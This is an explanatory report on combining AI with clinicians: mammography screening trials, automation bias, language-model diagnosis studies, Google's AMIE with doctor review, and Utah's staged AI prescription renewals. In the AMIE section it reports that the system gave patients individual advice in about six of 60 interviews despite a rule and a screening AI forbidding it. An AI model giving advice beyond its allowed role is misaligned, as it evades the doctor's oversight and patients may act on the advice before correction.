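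In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel leans towards thinking the benefit is real, pointing out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence either way, but the trial did not measure them.

MASAI also introduced the score, the marks, the instruction about the top 1% and the single reading together, so the trial doesn't show that a second radiologist contributes nothing to scans scoring 1 to 9. The marks and the instruction may have helped radiologists find more extra cancers among the high-scoring scans than they missed among the low-scoring ones for lack of a second reader. Which change produced the result matters for a programme that only wants to drop the second reader, but not for one that adopts the whole package.

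### The German study: a "normal" label and a safety net

Germany's PRAIM study used a different arrangement, with 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software from Vara that classifies a scan only when its confidence is high. It labelled 56.7% of the scans "normal", and radiologists using the software could see that label in their worklist before they opened the scan.

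A safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. The radiologist first read each of these scans without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, an alert highlighted a region of the image and prompted them to look again, and they could accept or reject the suggestion. The software gave no assessment of the remaining scans.

The alert comes after the radiologist has formed a view, so a wrong alert can't distort the first reading. Alerts appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer, about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist may have flagged some of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer.

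In PRAIM, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for ordinary double reading, and led to slightly fewer recalls. But the study was not randomised, and these figures depend heavily on a statistical correction.

Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software or their old viewer. Some used the AI software to read the scans it had labelled normal, then switched to the old viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI software couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because a consensus conference ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy scans. The software labelled 59.4% of its scans normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

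The researchers learned of this while still collecting data and changed their analysis plan. The new analysis accounted for which radiologists had read a scan and whether the software had labelled it normal. It gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and the AI group had clearly more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The correction more than doubled the AI group's relative advantage in detection and changed its recall rate from higher than the control group's to slightly lower.

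PRAIM's correction may well be right. The researchers chose the method by testing several on simulated data, and when they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the effect almost vanished. But the correction can only account for influences that someone recorded. If a radiologist opened a scan in the AI software, noticed something odd and went back to the old viewer for that reason, the data would not show it. In MASAI a computer allocated each woman at random, so nothing about her scan could affect which group she was in. PRAIM also hasn't reported interval cancer results yet, and some of its authors work for Vara.

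### Learning where the radiologist does better

The cut-off scores in MASAI and PRAIM were fixed before the radiologists started reading. CoDoC, an older research system, learned from past cases when to rely on an AI tool and when to defer to a clinician (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* bases this approach on the observation that diagnostic AI and clinical experts have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

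For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinician did better in each range of scores. The AI then scores each new scan. If the score falls in a range where the AI did better, the AI's answer stands. Otherwise, the scan goes to a clinician. Chow's rule, by contrast, uses only the machine's own chance of error and a fixed penalty for passing a case on.

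In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital has 10,000 past scans, 60 of them with cancer, and divides the AI's scores into three bands. The hospital counts a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as a false recall. The two loss columns show the total harm on that scale.

| Score band | Scans | Cancers | AI: missed, false recalls | Clinicians: missed, false recalls | AI's loss | Clinicians' loss |
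|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Middle | 1,800 | 17 | 7, 300 | 5, 130 | 440 | 230 |
| High | 200 | 40 | 0, 160 | 6, 60 | 160 | 180 |

The AI has a lower loss than the clinicians in every band except the middle one. The total loss would be 660 if the AI read every scan and 530 if the clinicians did. If the clinicians read only the middle band and the AI read the rest, the loss would fall to 450, and the clinicians would read 1,800 scans instead of 10,000.

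The division between the AI and the clinicians depends on how many false recalls the hospital counts as equal to one missed cancer. If the number were only 10, the clinicians would do better in the high band too. They would take over the low band only if the number were above 80. The low band is also the hardest to learn about, because its figures are based on only three cancers. Whether the clinicians found one or two of them is largely luck, so a real system would need far more data there than the example has.

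CoDoC's developers tested it on stored data from UK screening. Compared with double reading, it produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial AI systems they tried.

However, stored readings may not predict how people will behave under the new arrangement, because the radiologists who made them were working through an ordinary mix of scans. In the example, the middle band has about 9 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6 overall. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a worklist with an unusual share of cancers may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist flags a scan as suspicious. A programme that used learned deferral would therefore have to measure its readers' performance again after the switch.

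### A single reader who has seen the score

Knowing the AI's assessment may also change how a radiologist reads a scan. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in 2023, describes the experiment that supplied real numbers for the arithmetic of a check. The simulated AI suggested grades on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The full results also include a third group of radiologists, with moderate experience.

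| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Moderate experience gave hardly any protection against false suggestions (middle row). Experience made a clearer difference when the false suggestion was too high. Inexperienced radiologists followed those suggestions significantly more than either of the other groups, which would lead to needless recalls in a screening programme.

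When only one radiologist reads a scan, an AI score that is too low is the greater danger, because no colleague will look at the scan afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS screening readers interpreted 60 scans with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer.

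On those figures, if an AI wrongly scored 100 cancers as low risk, one radiologist reading without the AI would find 71 of them, and one who had seen its output would find 39. Two radiologists reading without it would find about 92 if their mistakes were unrelated, but the true figure is lower because both will tend to miss the same difficult cancers. Even so, a single radiologist who sees the AI's output is a much weaker check on it than the two they replace.

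The resulting harm depends on how many cancers the AI gives a low score. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a reader would meet at work, and the readings had no consequences for patients. MASAI is a better guide to the total effect, and its upper limit for any increase in interval cancers is about 18%.

Lång and colleagues meant to exploit the bias. They expected that a low score would make radiologists slower to recall a healthy woman and that a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. But they warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe.

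PRAIM may show the same problem. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate in the AI group would fit with the label making radiologists less alert, but the cancer counts are small, and the way radiologists chose their viewer could also explain the difference.

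In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests remedies that include showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. A more direct remedy is to hide the score until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, as PRAIM did with its safety net. That would probably reduce the time saved, since radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others.

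### Scans that no radiologist reads

If radiologists rarely find anything on a scan after seeing that it scored low, a programme could leave those scans unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal in PRAIM, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and the recall rate 15% lower.

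This result is calculated from data that already needed a large correction. The higher detection comes from the scans that people still read, where the safety net operates, not from leaving the others unread. It more than makes up for the 20 cancers in the AI group that would have been missed among the unread scans. Among the scans that would have gone unread, radiologists also recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer, about 94 for every cancer. In the control group the ratio was about 45 to one.

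The second reading that screening programmes already pay for finds roughly one extra cancer per 2,300 readings. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 readings of scans scoring 1 to 7, so by that standard these readings were poor value. For scans scoring 8 or 9, they found one per 212 readings, so leaving those scans unread would be hard to defend.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first radiologist to read each scan, using 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the radiologists. Both figures are lower than MASAI's, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more cancers found later. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the radiologists, so the AI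 gave about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.

An AI that works well at one site may not work well at another with different scanners. The MASAI trial used one make of scanner, one AI system and one reading centre. When Google's system ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting anyone's care, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold. If radiologists read every scan, they might notice that the AI had started calling too many normal. Otherwise, the programme may not find out until women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings.

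Supporters can reply that the NHS researchers did find the problem before any woman's result depended on it. A programme could require a silent trial of this kind at each new site. Reviewing a sample of scans later is of limited use, because at PRAIM's rates a radiologist who re-read 10,000 scans labelled normal would find only one or two cancers. Monitoring the share of scans that the AI labels normal would be quicker, since a sudden change would show up within days.

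**Under-represented groups.** The NHS study found no systematic differences between demographic groups, which is encouraging, but cancers are so rare that even this study may have missed a gap affecting a small group. Screening found roughly 1,000 cancers in the study, so a group that made up 2% of the women would have had about 20. The MASAI researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so their trial can't show whether the AI does worse for some racial or ethnic groups. Human readers may also do worse for some groups, so the AI should be compared with them, and a programme would need data from several countries to do that.

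A woman may report a lump that does not show on her scan, and a score based only on the image would not reflect it. Among MASAI scans scored 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls were based on symptoms the women had reported. A simple solution is to send every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist, whatever her score.

**Liability.** Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet established medical and legal requirements, whereas using AI as a standalone reader is ethically and legally uncertain. If nobody reads a scan and the woman later develops cancer, a court has no radiologist's judgement to examine. Under the approach Japan's METI takes to relied-on AI, the court would instead examine whether the screening programme had built and monitored a sound process, but European courts don't have to follow that approach. Eisemann and colleagues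 want guidelines to define where AI-supported reading can replace double reading, once the risks, benefits and legal implications have been assessed.

Countries have been quicker to adopt AI in breast screening than to remove radiologists from it. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff, and further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), says the MASAI results may be a reason to use AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. The results don't support letting AI read scans alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan in her trial.

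**Women's wishes** are the hardest part to settle from these studies. Only 127 of the 80,160 women who came for screening during MASAI's interim period opted out, which suggests that few objected to AI support. But every participant had at least one human reader, so their consent is weak evidence that they would accept having none. A programme could let each woman choose whether a radiologist reads her scan. A reading takes less than a minute on average, and most of the burden would fall on the woman, who might be recalled for a false alarm. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled about 12 of every 1,000 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal, and found cancer in about one in 7,700 of them. Some women would accept that risk of a false alarm to have a human reading and others would not, so a programme that offers the choice should give them both numbers.

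## Diagnosis with language models: when a doctor's override helps or harms

A radiologist reading a mammogram mostly decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, but a doctor whose patient has a fever and a rash must choose among dozens of diseases. For such cases, doctors increasingly consult a large language model, a system like ChatGPT that answers in ordinary prose. The model gives a diagnosis with reasons that the doctor can check, but the reasons can be just as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong.

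### GPT-4 with and without a doctor

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, then one of the best models available, made doctors better at diagnosis (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They recruited 50 American doctors in general specialties, about half of them still in training. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The rest had only the usual resources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases (vignettes).

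The vignettes described real patients and were unpublished, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each one, the doctor listed three plausible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group the doctor was in scored every part of the answer, so a correct diagnosis earned only some of the points.

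The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so GPT-4 may have helped a little or not at all. But GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4, though that estimate is rough because there were only six cases (the interval ran from 2 to 30).

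So the doctors who had GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, whereas the researchers had refined theirs beforehand. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation. The scoring rewarded complete lists of findings, which may also have favoured GPT-4, because a model writes such lists in seconds and a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut them short.

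Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had already questioned and examined each patient, decided which facts mattered and written them up as vignettes. The researchers made the vignettes harder in one respect, by replacing technical terms that would give the answer away with plain descriptions such as "purple, red, lacy rash", but someone had still looked at the patient's skin and thought the rash worth recording. A vignette also can't show whether a patient seems frightened, leaves out half their medicines, or has nobody at home to help.

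### Newer models and real patients

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials have given doctors more help in using such models. Goh's group ran a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of these trials, notes that the doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

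In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested whether a better way of working together would close the gap. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to collaborate on a diagnosis, with the AI giving either the first opinion or a second opinion after the doctor's. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements beat conventional resources, but the trial did not show that working together beat the AI alone.

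Newer models have widened the gap between AI and doctors on written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. In another test, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors normally have all three, so the comparison exaggerates the AI's lead over ordinary care.

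Evidence from real patients is scarcer. M3 Global Research, a medical research company, summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* in which Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on training cases and on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Across the tasks, the model's answers included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, more often than the doctors' did. Real charts are a better test than vignettes because they are messier, but hospital staff had already examined and questioned the patients to write them.

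In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. That is a large benefit, but adjusting one drug's dose against a measured blood sugar level is a far narrower task than diagnosis. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists the recent comparisons of doctors and AI and concludes that they do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care, because most use simulated cases.

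### A doctor has to know which answers are wrong

The pattern in Goh's trial is also common outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in average performance as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference by the spread of individual results so that experiments with different scales can be compared. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

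| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This depended mostly on which one that was (last two rows). The pair beat both when the person was better alone, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did better than the person and worse than the AI.

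One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screen and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they did worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which beat both the people and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That remains a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the fact that overriding an AI improves accuracy only when it corrects more errors than it introduces.

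A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so the person and the AI together beat the AI alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are correct. Someone who overrode this AI at random would be right only 27% of the time, and even less often if the AI were more accurate.

Diagnosis is harder still, because a doctor who rightly rejects the AI's answer does no good if they replace it with another wrong one.

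These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read them. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* of 0.53), and human-AI pairs again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* of −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The human audits of the agents' work were also small.

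Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors build on the earlier analysis in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the co-authors have financial interests in this outcome. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

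The meta-analysis supports the essay only up to a point. Its results varied widely, so an average over hotel reviews, birds and medical cases can't establish what happens in a particular clinic. It also used accuracy and similar measures, which generally count a missed heart attack the same as a minor mistake. Doctors also usually do better with AI than without it, so a hospital that isn't allowed to use AI alone, or doesn't trust it enough to, still has good reason to give doctors access to it.

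### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an AI's advice to see whether doctors would catch them. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

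Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) for reasoning and 18.3 points for the doctor's first-choice diagnosis. These figures average over all six vignettes, but only three had errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the losses on the flawed vignettes were about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

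The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the cause of the loss is uncertain. Suppose doctors choose the right diagnosis 75% of the time by themselves and 90% of the time with good advice. Doctors who recognized the flawed advice and ignored it would still score 15 points lower on those vignettes than if they had received good advice. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the lack of good advice. The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but without a group that worked unaided, they can't tell how much of it the bias caused.

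*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. A doctor who accepts wrong advice is over-relying on the AI, and one who rejects right advice is under-relying on it. An accuracy score combines these two errors, even though they call for opposite remedies.

Take two hospitals, in an invented example, where an AI gives wrong advice on 100 of 1,000 cases.

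| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 60 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 80 |
| Hospital B | 20 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 80 |

Both hospitals end up with 80 errors, so they are equally accurate. A course that taught doctors to doubt the AI would probably help at Hospital A and do harm at Hospital B.

Even this count can be misleading, because a doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have already held the same wrong view. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore have participants give a first answer, see the advice and then decide whether to change their answer. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the advice could have made a difference, and count how often doctors who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer and how often doctors who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. A hospital could collect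 the same data by recording a doctor's first opinion before showing the AI's.

Results from this field may not carry over to hospitals, since 20 of the 22 papers tested lay people and about a third used a simulated AI. But in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors trusted a wrong output from a reasoning model in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. Both mistakes persisted with an AI that used tools and let doctors inspect its steps, though they were less common overall.

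Explanations have a mixed record as a remedy. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on human-AI pairs. The 2026 one linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but that analysis was exploratory.

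A more promising remedy is to show doctors which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

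Given the arithmetic, this is the kind of help doctors need, because it directs their doubt at particular cases rather than just making them more sceptical of everything. But the errors were clinically significant and planted deliberately, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than those a model makes by itself. If all the models share a mistake, the light will be green when it should be red.

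### Dividing the cases

If doctors often can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, a hospital could stop asking them to judge cases the AI has already judged. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who both study AI in medicine, have proposed dividing cases between doctors and AI instead. CoDoC applied a similar idea to mammograms. In general practice, the AI might handle simple urinary infections while the doctor sees patients with several illnesses.

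The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 patients, 800 have routine problems and 200 have complicated ones. The AI errs on 2% of the routine cases and 20% of the complicated ones. The doctor, working alone, errs on 5% of the routine cases and 10% of the complicated ones. When the doctor reviews the AI's answers, they correct 40% of its errors on routine cases and 60% on complicated ones, but in both groups they also change 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

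| Arrangement | Errors, routine | Errors, complicated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Doctor alone | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Doctor reviews every AI answer | 33 | 21 | 54 |
| AI takes routine cases, doctor takes the rest | 16 | 20 | 36 |

Having the doctor review every case works barely better than using the AI alone, because the doctor changes about 24 right answers to wrong ones among the routine cases. Dividing the cases between the doctor and the AI avoids those errors and still uses the doctor where the doctor is better.

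There is little direct evidence for Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to split the caseload. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned parts of the work to people and AI in advance. On average, those pairs did better than either people or AI alone, but the result was far from statistically significant. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the labour did better than other pairs, though researchers may choose to divide tasks where pairs do well anyway. Both findings also concern splitting a task into parts rather than splitting a caseload.

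**Unusual cases** are the most serious objection to division, because someone must decide that a case is routine before anyone has diagnosed it. A backache that looks ordinary is occasionally a spinal infection. Suppose 20 of the 200 complicated cases in the example look routine and go to the AI, which gets 16 wrong. Total errors rise from 36 to 50. Division is still the best of the four arrangements, but it loses most of its advantage, and the additional errors affect patients no doctor has seen.

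Emanuel and colleagues concede in their essay that some studies still find doctors equal to or better than AI on cases with atypical features. A hospital could respond by sending certain patients, such as those with a transplant or a recent operation, to a doctor whatever their symptoms, and by letting the AI refer any case unlike those in its training data to a doctor. It could also bring back patients who haven't improved after a few days. Doctors miss unusual cases too, so a fair test would compare how many this system catches with how many a busy doctor would.

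**Patients' wishes** may also be a reason to keep a doctor involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. That is an intuition about one frightening situation, in which the patient needs physical care as well as a diagnosis. Someone who wants a sore throat assessed at midnight may feel differently. A clinic could let patients choose, as a screening programme could, but they have little choice if they must wait three weeks to see a doctor.

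**Responsibility** is the hardest to arrange in practice. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes that regulation and liability rules are written for care that a human supervises, and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. Supporters of division can answer that the present arrangement often assigns responsibility badly, because a doctor who signs a hundred AI diagnoses a day is responsible on paper for errors they had no real chance of catching. If the AI handled a class of cases alone, its maker or the clinic could be responsible for them, much as METI's guide would have a court examine the process behind an AI that someone relied on. But legislators would have to change the rules first, and Utah's staged removal of the doctor's check covers only prescription renewals.

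### AMIE: the AI asks the questions and a doctor approves the advice

Google has tested a way to divide the work on each case between an AI and a doctor while the doctor stays legally responsible. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted Google's medical chatbot AMIE so that it interviews the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI screens every message and rewrites any that do either. After the interview, the system writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks to see the patient.

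The researchers tested the system on 60 scenarios, with actors playing the patients by text chat. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews, also without being allowed to give advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them.

The AI covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the examiners had listed, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct, as graded by another AI, in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

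Out of 60 scenarios in each group, the reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic part of 12 notes by early-career doctors, 10 by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and only 4 by the AI. They made that part worse in 13 of the AI's notes. As in the meta-analysis, reviewers added more where the first author was weaker. The reviewers weren't told which notes came from a machine, so a general prejudice for or against AI probably doesn't explain the result, unless the AI's wordier style revealed which notes were its own.

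However, these counts don't show that patients would be better off without the review. Reviewers often shortened the AI's notes by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, which may explain some of the lower ratings. They also removed invented details and added instructions about when a patient needed more urgent care. One such instruction could help patients more than several slightly worse lists of diagnoses would harm them. The loss was smaller for treatment plans, where a mistake affects the patient more directly.

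Independent doctors approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the AI's cases, most often objecting that the reviewer had not edited the note properly. So besides making changes they shouldn't have, reviewers failed to make changes that were needed. In about 6 of the 60 interviews, the AI also gave the patient individual advice despite the second AI's screening. A doctor who reads the transcript the next morning can correct that advice, but the patient may already have acted on it.

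Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. Doctors rarely interview patients by text, and they are almost never told to keep their diagnosis from the patient. The comparison between AI and human interviewers is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison of notes before and after editing.

### When the reviewer loses practice

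Under Japan's list, an organisation should consider the ability of the person who judges, but that ability may change once the person starts working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In an observational study of colonoscopy in Poland, published in 2025, researchers compared how often doctors found growths without AI before and after they had grown used to having it. The concern is that doctors who rely on the marks search less well without them. Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and colleagues consider such a loss of skill among endoscopists already documented.

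An observational study can't prove that AI caused a decline, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have had more patients to see in a day. The examinations a clinic still does without AI after adopting it may also differ from the earlier ones. Comparing these doctors over the same period with doctors who had never used AI would help rule out some of these explanations, and a randomised trial would rule out more.

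Unaided skill still matters a great deal for a doctor who checks an AI, even if the AI is always available, because finding what the AI has missed is an unaided task. The CT reviewer cut 50 errors to 39 by catching 60% of them. If that reviewer's skill declined until they caught only 30%, they would correct 15 errors and still add 19, leaving 54. The check would then do more harm than good, even though the hospital's rules and staff had not changed.

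The long-term effect of language models on doctors is largely unknown. The trials described here lasted for only a handful of cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results do not show whether people keep their skills. A hospital could watch for a decline by testing its doctors without AI every few months, on stored cases with known answers. This would take doctors' time but put no patient at risk, whereas having them treat some patients without AI to stay in practice could deprive those patients of a more accurate diagnosis.

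If doctors worked unaided on complicated cases and left all the routine ones to an AI, they would maintain some skills but put others at risk. Trainees learn what an unusual backache looks like partly by seeing hundreds of ordinary ones. Hospitals would have to give them that experience in some other way, perhaps by having them diagnose a share of the routine patients before they see the AI's answer.

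## Utah's prescription renewals: removing the doctor's check in stages

An AI can take over routine cases only where the law lets it act without a doctor. In January 2026, Utah announced an experiment that allows this for prescription renewals, which let a patient keep taking a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, uses AI to decide on the renewals. Doctors check every renewal at first and are meant to check only a sample later.

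### What Utah agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to an AI product for a limited period. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can't do so without the agency that regulates the field, which here was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties had signed by late October 2025.

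The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement, but did not give it a medical licence. The promise also covers doctors who are named as the prescriber on a renewal but never dealt with the patient. It lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the office can end it at any time. Patients who are harmed can still sue the company.

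The agreement covers 192 drugs, from vitamin E to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The agreement excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about other medicines, recent changes in health and any blood tests that were due.

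The system defers to a doctor if the case falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts (for example, Surescripts shows a newer prescription at another dose), or if the drug may be causing harm. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI issued the renewal. The AI is meant to eventually approve renewals alone, but a doctor can still reconsider requests it refuses. Some insurance rules similarly require a human only for refusals. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter asked for a normally eligible drug, but the system refused and transferred the reporter to a video call.

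### Three stages of review

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

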